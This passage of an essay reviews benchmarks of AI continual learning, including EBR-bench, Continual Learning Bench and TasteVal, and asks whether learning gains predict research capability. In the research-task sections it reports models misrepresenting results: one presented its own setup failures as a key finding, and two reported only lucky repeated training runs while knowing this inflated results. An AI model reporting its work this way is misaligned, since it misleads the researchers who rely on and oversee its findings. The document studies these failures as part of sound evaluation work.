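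The database contains Amazon product reviews, and its tables and columns have deliberately unhelpful names. One table is called g2_reviews, and a column called vrf records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may send up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. A system that remembers the conventions can soon answer with very few queries. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database with new table names and column formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

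To compare learning gains across domains, Asawa and colleagues put them on a common scale. With "stateful" for a system's reward with its earlier experience and "stateless" for its reward without it,

normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) ÷ (maximum − stateless)

This is the fraction of the possible improvement that the system achieved. Here are two invented systems that answer every database question correctly, with the maximum reward set at 1 for simplicity:

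| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Queries without experience | 12 | 6 |
| Queries with experience | 6 | 3 |
| Stateless reward | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Stateful reward | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Normalized gain | 50% | 50% |

System Q is better at the job before and after, but each system closed half the distance to a perfect score. The physicist Richard Hake used the same formula in 1998 to compare physics courses, testing students before and after teaching. Such human gain scores depend on tests from two different occasions, whereas both of a system's runs here contain the same problems, so an easy problem raises both rewards. Random error can still distort the result, especially near a perfect score. If a system's stateless reward is 0.95, an error of 0.02 in its stateful reward changes its normalized gain by 40 percentage points.

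Asawa and colleagues also report a normalized reward, which measures performance with experience on a scale where 0 is the stateless result of GPT-5.4 and 100% is the maximum. These are some of their results, averaged over the six domains:

| Where experience goes | Model | Normalized gain | Normalized reward | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30 |
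| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $32 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Mem0 (database) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18 |
| ACE (playbook) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% | $50 |
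| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% | $8 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15 |

Keeping the whole history in context worked best, and the most expensive memory system, ACE, was among the least effective. Mem0 was an exception, because with GPT-5.4 it gained as much as plain context at the same cost. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models and also found that adding a memory system did not reliably improve on the harness's built-in memory.

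One reason is that systems retained information that was wrong or out of date. In the database task, models often drew a false conclusion early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were incorrect. Another reason is that the sequences are short enough for plain context to work well. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer, and a memory system that discards detail is more useful when the full history no longer fits in context.

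Gains also varied widely around the average from domain to domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context clearly learned to forecast sales and map the radio band. In the database task, experience mostly kept it from scoring zero. It gained very little from experience in the codebase, in poker or in the survival studies, where every system seemed to follow misleading correlations. Some of the gain is closer to keeping records than to discovering rules. In the radio task, for example, a system does better largely by continuing to list transmitters that have gone silent.

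### Stronger models and larger gains

Opus 4.7 is newer, more expensive and generally more capable than Sonnet 4.6, yet it gained less from experience. The 5.9-point gap is only slightly larger than its uncertainty, which is about 5.5 points if the two errors are independent. The gap is much clearer between the two Gemini models, where the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 10 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

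It would be more informative to know whether Opus starts ahead on these particular tasks. For a single task, the two published percentages are enough to work out a system's stateless score, on the same scale as its normalized reward:

stateless score = 1 − (1 − normalized reward) ÷ (1 − normalized gain)

The formula is only approximate when applied to averages. It gives starting scores of −0.04 for Sonnet and −0.12 for Opus, so Opus seems to start behind and then learn less. But the online leaderboard of Asawa and colleagues, which still listed the same 12 systems in late November, gives Opus a normalized reward of 18.3% instead of 10.2%, with the same gain. It gives Sonnet a reward of 19.6% and a gain of 24.1%. With these figures, the starting scores are −0.06 for Sonnet and −0.01 for Opus, which puts Opus slightly ahead. Only the leaderboard figures suggest that the model that starts ahead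 on these tasks learns less. Both sets of figures suggest that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to its gain.

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu et al., 2026) separates ability from learning in a similar way. In one of its three tests, a model asks up to 20 questions to explain a mysterious story, once without preparation and once after seeing the solutions to six other mysteries. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score after seeing the solutions, 44.4 out of 100, but that was only 2.8 points higher than without them. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 12.6 points to reach 37.1, and its gain was the only one clearly larger than zero.

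Another of their tests has a person teach the model a computation, which it then applies to new inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems if the lesson included an explanation and code, but only 6% if it included just the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%. These models could adapt a method much better than they could reconstruct one from an example of its result. A long record of past answers may therefore teach a system very little unless it also contains the reasoning behind them. (The third test gives a model a vending-machine business to run for a simulated year.)

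However, *ContinualSkillBench* finds that stronger models benefit more reliably than weaker ones from keeping a collection of learned skills. Both findings can be right. A model needs some ability to write a useful note and recognise when it applies, but among models with enough of that ability, other differences may matter more.

A gain also depends on how closely the tasks are related. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues that uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning. In some sequences, later tasks are designed to require pieces of earlier solutions. For example, a system might write a program to read dates in one task and need it again three tasks later. AgentCL compares these sequences with ordinary ones with no guaranteed overlap. If a system improved equally in both, it probably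 learned something general, such as how to use the test's tools, rather than reusing particular solutions.

Newer tests use longer sequences that are closer to office work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five linked assignments, drawn from 89 professional roles. *MetaClaw* (2026) tests an agent over 44 simulated workdays. The agent receives corrections after its answers, and the workplace rules change during that time.

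### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a system improves when it repeats the same difficult task. The task is the first five days of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies during training. They receive the rules and a list of the cards, and they can keep notes between playthroughs. Only the last few playthroughs count, so a model can use the earlier ones to experiment.

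Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs of the game. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher.

Their tactics explain much of this. Players begin each day with a deck of 24 cards, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Hazards cause "fatigue", which removes extra cards. If a player also draws one card per round, then

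rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert who keeps fatigue to 0.6 gets 15 rounds, while random play causes fatigue of 3.5 and gives about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged fatigue of 2.1, which gave them fewer than 8 rounds, and did not learn to reduce it. They also experimented very little. Players can choose among 32 basic types of deck, and Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest, but the models used their most-used type in at least half of their practice games.

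The initial comparison with people was weak because the expert score of 20 out of 21 came from one experienced player's recollection of a recent game. Epoch gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player, which raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models achieved between two and three more. In July these differences had been close to zero or negative.

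Better models probably account for much of the change, since Epoch observed that more capable models took better notes. But from late August, the test's instructions also made it clearer that models had to discover the 21 objectives for themselves, and a model that understands this has more reason to explore. Opus 5.5's gain of five is also the highest among several models and settings, and Epoch had reduced its larger experiments from ten runs to five, so a repeat might well produce a smaller gain.

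### Why people and models need different learning scores

For AI systems, Epoch uses the same kind of control as Continual Learning Bench. In one set of runs, the model gets ten playthroughs, and only the last two count. In another, it gets only two and is told to score as high as possible immediately. Epoch takes the better of the two scored playthroughs in each case and subtracts the two-playthrough result from the ten-playthrough result. Using the better of two in both cases avoids showing a gain where there was no learning. Suppose a player who never improves completes 4 or 8 objectives with equal probability. The average score is 6, but the better of two scores averages 7, so comparing this with an ordinary average would show a gain of one objective.

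Nobody can erase a person's memory of the first eight games, so Epoch measures people's learning by subtracting the better of their first two scores from the better of their last two. This may exaggerate how much they learn, because they knew that the early games would not count. For example, someone who could score 6 at first might score only 4 because they are exploring, then reach 12 by the end. Epoch's method would give them a learning score of 8. If Epoch could instead subtract the 6 they were able to score without practice, their learning score would be 6.

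Epoch considers the problem small because the game is hard for beginners and the records show that people earnestly tried from the start. A second group of people who played only twice would provide a better control, but it would have to be large because skill at board games varies widely.

The human group was small and unusual. Epoch recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. Some already knew the game. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for scoring at least 10 and another 25% for scoring at least 15. The best player achieved all 21 objectives. Epoch now says that leading models score above the human median on average and occasionally match the best player. But these comparisons use final scores, so a model that starts higher can beat the median player even if the player learns more.

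### The banned card and the audit

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. It had found a card that let it avoid most of the game's difficulties, including fatigue and slow travel. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it. The best human player had also exploited it.

In September Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from the reference files because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model could find a single trick. It tested several other leading models and found that the ban made no significant difference to their scores.

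The ban makes sense because a model that always scores 21 has no room to improve, so the test can't measure its learning. But finding an overlooked strategy is also part of learning a game, and what it shows depends on when the model finds it. A model that spots the card in the rules before its first game has reasoned well, while one that discovers its power in the seventh game has learned from experience. Both could finish with a perfect score, but the first would have a learning score of zero.

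Epoch also paid an outside organisation, Generality Labs, to audit the benchmark in July. The auditors praised it as a test of playing a game but were less sure that it measured continual learning. They thought the setup made it unnecessarily hard for models to show what they could learn. Models failed to correct contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, using the same compaction method for every model, and allowing more playthroughs.

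Epoch had just introduced the shorter control runs, which partly met the auditors' request to isolate the effect of notes. It rejected most of the other suggestions because it wanted to test models as customers would use them and because it counts organising notes as part of the ability to learn. It did try 18 playthroughs but stopped because the extra games had little effect. Either the models had learned most of what they could by the tenth game, or their notes had no room for more useful information.

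Epoch's own experiments give some support to the auditors. When Epoch made models compact their history more often, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. These changes equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most leading models gained from practice in October. A learning score on this test therefore depends on both the model and its memory settings, and different settings could change which model appears to learn more.

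### Do the weights have to change?

Every system in Continual Learning Bench and EBR-bench learns with fixed weights. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks this is the wrong approach. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models can't learn on the job and that an agent that learned continually would not need a separate training phase.

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sutton and Khurram Javed give a general reason for agents to keep learning. The world is far larger than any agent, so no agent can store the right response to everything it might meet. It does better to use its limited capacity for its current situation and adjust as that changes. Faster computers will not remove this need, because other agents in the world will have them too.

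A small example shows the advantage of continuing to adjust. A program that can store only one number has to predict a sequence that alternates between 20 ones and 20 zeros. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the program instead changes its number to match the latest value, it is wrong once every 20 steps, and the average squared error falls to 0.05. Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver found the same effect in a more realistic problem in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007). A program for playing Go on a small board did better when it kept adjusting its weights during play than when it settled on one set, even though the rules of Go never change.

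This is good evidence against a fixed predictor with no memory, but a language model can use its context window as memory. Its weights can store the rule "predict the latest value" while the context holds the latest value. Context and notes are less likely to be enough when people can't easily write down what they have learned. The biologist's assistant who learns to recognise a macrophage on one laboratory's slides may not be able to explain how, and a note to "look more carefully at the edges" would not give another assistant the same skill.

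Ordinary methods of changing weights also have trouble with long periods of learning, and forgetting is only one reason. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about as poor as a simple linear network, because the networks were losing the ability to learn. Resetting a few of the least useful units at regular intervals prevented this, though language models are far larger than these networks.

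On the other side, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that a system can keep learning while its underlying model stays the same, as long as it gets better at organising and using its memory. Dario Amodei has suggested that long contexts may provide most of what models need, and that making contexts longer is an engineering problem. The best evidence for this view is how quickly systems with fixed weights have improved. Learning scores on EBR-bench rose from about zero to between two and five objectives in three months, and models now find the rules of most ARC-AGI-3 games within a session. A company can also inspect a system's notes and undo mistakes in them.

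But nobody tested a weight-updating system on Continual Learning Bench, so its results show only that plain context beat the available memory systems. Even the best result was only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Both benchmarks used short task sequences, so neither shows whether notes would still be enough after several years in a job. A direct test would give one model the same long series of tasks twice, once with notes and once with weight updates, with equal computing power and far more experience than its context window could hold.

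The methods may also work together. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues show a model a demonstration in its context, then train the model to respond the same way without the demonstration. The model therefore learns from the context first and keeps the result in its weights. They report less forgetting than with ordinary training on the same demonstrations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also includes a role for weight updates, mainly for knowledge that is stable, well tested and frequently used. For example, an AI system could keep this week's database conventions in its notes and move a skill it has needed every day for a year into its weights.

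## Whether measures of learning help predict research capability

Continual Learning Bench and EBR-bench show that AI systems differ in how much they gain from experience, but their tasks include database queries, poker hands and a board game. A laboratory choosing a system for research would want to know whether systems that gain more also do better research. The answer depends partly on how much of research consists of learning during the work.

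### What researchers learn on the job

Someone who joins a research project has to learn how its code and data are organised, and this can take most of their time. Researchers at METR found in 2025 that contractors who could program but didn't know a project's code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix the same problems.

Researchers also have to learn from experiments that go wrong. If a new training method fails to improve a model, the idea may be bad, the code may contain a bug, or the result may be noise. A good researcher chooses a next experiment that can distinguish these explanations. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment from Epoch AI's tests on its own office work, in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Finally,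 researchers carry lessons from one project to the next. For example, they may remember that a certain instrument drifts after an hour.

Other parts of research may need only existing skill, such as running a standard statistical analysis or proving a theorem with known methods. Judging research proposals could be another. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, and the model must pick the better one in each pair. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 50% for guessing. The model gets no feedback between pairs, so the score measures skill it already had. But human researchers presumably acquired much of their judgement by seeing how earlier projects turned out.

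How much learning a project requires also depends on who does it. A model that trained on a public codebase can skip the weeks a newcomer would spend reading it, but has no such advantage with a company's private code.

### RE-Bench and time horizons

*RE-Bench*, published in 2024 by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine-learning research problems, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

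The rise in people's scores between two and eight hours is consistent with the idea that people learned from the longer time and agents did not, since a newcomer spends the first hours reading code and has little to submit. But the 32-hour result came from taking the best of several separate attempts. Nobody carried anything from one attempt to the next, so that part of the human advantage reflects variation between attempts. The final scores in *RE-Bench* reflect both skill and learning, so they can't be used to separate the two.

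Those results are now out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. It also updates METR's estimates of *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

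Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

A time horizon is a static score, because each task is separate. Longer tasks probably require more learning along the way, but a model can also finish them by already knowing what a person would have to find out. Suppose a maintainer needs one hour to fix a bug and a contractor needs ten, mostly to learn the code. A model that fixes the bug gets credit for a ten-hour task whether it learned the code quickly or had seen it in training.

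This may help explain why benchmarks give much longer horizons than work inside AI companies does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons estimated from benchmarks, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Company researchers presumably judge a task's length by how long it would take someone who knows the company's code. If outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long, that difference could account for much of the gap. The rest could come from vaguer goals, stricter standards or errors in Naam's conversion from benchmark scores to horizons.

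The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

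### Results per hour of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures efficiency in research more directly. It uses eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results, which keeps programming skill mostly out of the comparison. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and this repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

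Twenty-four human experts also acted as Researchers, with the same budget and the same coding model. At least two tried each task, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. The main score is the *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = hours of experiments the expert baseline needs ÷ hours the model needs

Both numbers are the time taken to reach the worse of the two final results. If the expert finishes at a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1, an older model, had a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert baseline needed about 2.8 hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

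Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

The two rates differ because progress on a task slows, so a slightly better result can take many more hours of experiments. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead scores 1.0 after 10 hours. Its compute multiplier is 4, although its score after 40 hours is only 10% higher than the expert's.

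The compute multiplier resembles Chollet's efficiency because it counts experience, in this case experiments, but it doesn't account for prior knowledge. One Researcher might get a multiplier of 2 because it knows a good method and proposes it first, and another because it starts badly and learns a lot from each failure. To separate these cases, a control run could have the same model plan all its experiments before seeing any results. The difference between the normal run and the control would be a learning gain measured on research itself.

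GPT-5 improved its solution after the first 30 hours of experiments in only 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models probably make better use of earlier results, which would be a sign of learning, but a model that tried random variations would also sometimes improve late.

Models were still worse than the experts at judging which results were real. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human Researchers first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several changes, which makes it harder to tell which one worked.

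Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 of these experiments from a description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. Predicting the same score as last time gave an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed half of that gap. A model could predict well because it learned from the run or because it already knew what usually works, but this would be a good test of learning if the researchers repeated it without the earlier scores.

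### Whole projects and first attempts

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem and a reliable score. InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of AI research without people, leaves more for the model to do. Owen reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper neither had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

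Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the lucky ones, which can make a useless method look good. If chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their results, so a failure to understand noise doesn't fully explain the problem.

Epoch then tested whether knowing the answer would help. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and in another experiment Epoch gave Fable 5 the text. None of them matched the paper's result, whereas Gemini won nearly every game in DiG-bench once it had the rules. Discovering the idea was therefore not the only obstacle in InnovationEval. Putting a known technique into practice takes both programming skill and learning from failed runs, and Fable 5.1 gave up on the paper's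 method after several bad results. The test doesn't show how much weakness in each of these contributed to the models' results.

Epoch's tests of models on its own work cover a wider range of tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Models did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's charts and still produced a cluttered one. It may not have learned the style, or it may lack the skill to follow it.

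In the November round, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that submits its first attempt has little chance to learn, so its score mostly reflects skill it already had. It might still be able to learn if someone made it try again. Epoch could test this by giving the model a reviewer's comments before a second attempt and comparing the result with a second attempt made without comments.

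The November results also suggest that a static score can miss something important. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the round was about as small as October's, a few tasks could have produced much of this difference. If the difference is real, possible reasons include ability to learn, judgement and relevant training.

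### What a second predictor adds

*Incremental validity* is how much adding a new measure to an existing measure improves a forecast. A learning measure may correlate well with research results and still add almost nothing to the static score if both contain the same information.

Let r₁ be the correlation between static scores and research results, r₂ the correlation between learning gains and research results, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two predictors. The share of the variation in research results that both predictors explain together is

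R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose r₁ is 0.8 and r₂ is 0.6. The static score alone explains 0.8², or 0.640, of the variance. The table shows the effect of adding the learning gain. The last column gives the approximate number of independent models needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

| Correlation between the predictors | Explained by both | Added by learning gain | Models needed |
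|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.782 | 0.142 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.053 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 0.643 | 0.003 | 900 |

If the static score and the learning gain correlate at 0.7, we would expect the gain to correlate with research results at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 just from its overlap with the static score. The actual correlation is 0.60, so the gain adds almost no new information. If the two predictors correlate at only 0.3, we would expect a correlation of 0.24, which is so far below 0.60 that the gain must add a lot of information the static score lacks.

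A weaker predictor can therefore be more useful than a stronger one. A learning measure that correlated at 0.3 with research results, but not at all with static scores, would add 0.09, nearly thirty times as much as the stronger measure in the last row. Among human applicants, the GRE General Test similarly added very little to a Subject Test.

Earlier results suggest that learning gains and static scores might not be closely correlated in AI systems. EvaLearn found no strong correlation between them, and in Continual Learning Bench some cheaper models gained more than expensive ones. A measure of learning could therefore improve predictions of research capability beyond what static scores provide, but only if learning gains also predict that capability, which neither benchmark tested.

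Even if adding learning gains to static scores improved forecasts of research results, that would not prove that learning is a separate ability. Suppose one general ability correlates at 0.8 with static scores, 0.6 with learning gains and 0.9 with research results, and the three have nothing else in common. Static scores alone would then explain about 52% of the variation in research results, and both measures together about 57%. Learning gains add about 5 percentage points only because they are a second, imperfect measure of the same ability. A second static test might add as much, so to show that learning matters in its own right, learning gains would have to improve the forecast more than another static test of similar reliability.

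### What TasteVal's comparison across models shows

Jaffe and Sherburn report something close to the first of these correlations. They plotted each model's compute multiplier against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for models before GPT-5.2 and one for models from then on, explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier. If we take this at face value, a learning measure could explain at most the remaining 5%.

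However, a similar pair of lines based on release dates explained 96%, so the static index was no better a predictor than release dates. Benchmark results and research efficiency have both risen quickly since 2023, and any two things that rise over the same years will correlate strongly. A learning measure would probably correlate with both for the same reason. These correlations don't help a laboratory choose between two models released in the same month.

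The leading models differ much less on the index. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, which tied at 166 points. On the seven TasteVal tasks that neither Opus 5.5 nor Fable 5.1 refused, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.25 and Fable 5.1 had 1.68, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. Opus 5.5 also had the largest gain on EBR-bench, but it was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index too, so choosing by the static score would have led to the same model.

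Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are a more interesting pair because they roughly tie on the index but Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch's tasks. Which model led on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, so a researcher could conclude either that learning scores predict real work or that they don't.

### A study that could settle the matter

A proper study would start with at least 20 models released within a few months of each other, from as many developers as possible. Each model would take a broad set of separate, one-shot tasks for its static score. It would also do several unrelated learning tasks with and without its earlier experience, as in Continual Learning Bench. The learning tasks would use different problems from the static test, because otherwise an unlucky result without experience would both lower the static score and raise the learning gain.

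The study would try to predict models' results on new research projects that no developer had seen. Some projects should fit within one session, and others should form linked series in which a lesson from the first project could help with the third. Experts would grade the work without knowing which model produced it. If learning across tasks matters for research, including learning gains should improve the forecast more for the linked series than for the single projects. This comparison would help separate learning from general differences in quality between models, which would affect both kinds of project.

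The researchers would publish their analysis plan in advance. They would first predict research results from static scores and release dates, then add a second static test, and then replace that test with the learning gain. Adding a predictor never worsens a formula's fit to the original data, so they should check the forecast on AI models released after they had fixed the formula.

**Few independent models.** Models from one developer share data, methods and often an earlier version, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the study had 30 models, five from each of six developers, and the correlation between models from the same developer was 0.6. By a standard formula for clustered samples, they would carry roughly as much information as

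30 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 9

independent models. Even the most favourable row of the earlier table requires 15. Including older and weaker models would increase the number, but it would bring back the problem that everything improves with time.

Ceilings are another obstacle because they leave no room for a learning gain and make static scores imprecise. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set was so nearly exhausted by March that the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 12 hours, had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding harder tasks is expensive because people have to do them too. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work and cost about $380,000 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for their experts. TasteVal avoids a fixed ceiling by using tasks where the best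 possible score is far beyond what experts achieve.

The harness can change which model appears to learn more, as it did on EBR-bench when Epoch made models compact their history more often. It can also create a false correlation between learning and research performance. If one company's memory software is better, its models will show larger gains and also do better on long research projects, even if the models themselves learn no better than others. This doesn't matter to a laboratory buying the whole system, but a study of the models themselves would have to run each one in several harnesses and use a different harness for the learning test than for the research.

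Rapid model releases and secrecy make all this harder. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable in five months, so a model doing a six-month project would be replaced before the project ended. Developers have much better records of how models perform in real research, but outsiders may not be able to publish them. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

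A smaller experiment could avoid the shortage of models by comparing each model with itself. Researchers would give one system dozens of series of linked projects and, in a randomly chosen half of the series, erase its notes after each project. Better results with the notes would show that learning between projects improves that system's research, and the precision would depend on the number of series. With results from only three or four models, researchers could say whether this kind of learning matters enough to be worth measuring. They would need many more models to find out whether a gain on a board game or a database predicts how much a model's research benefits from this learning.
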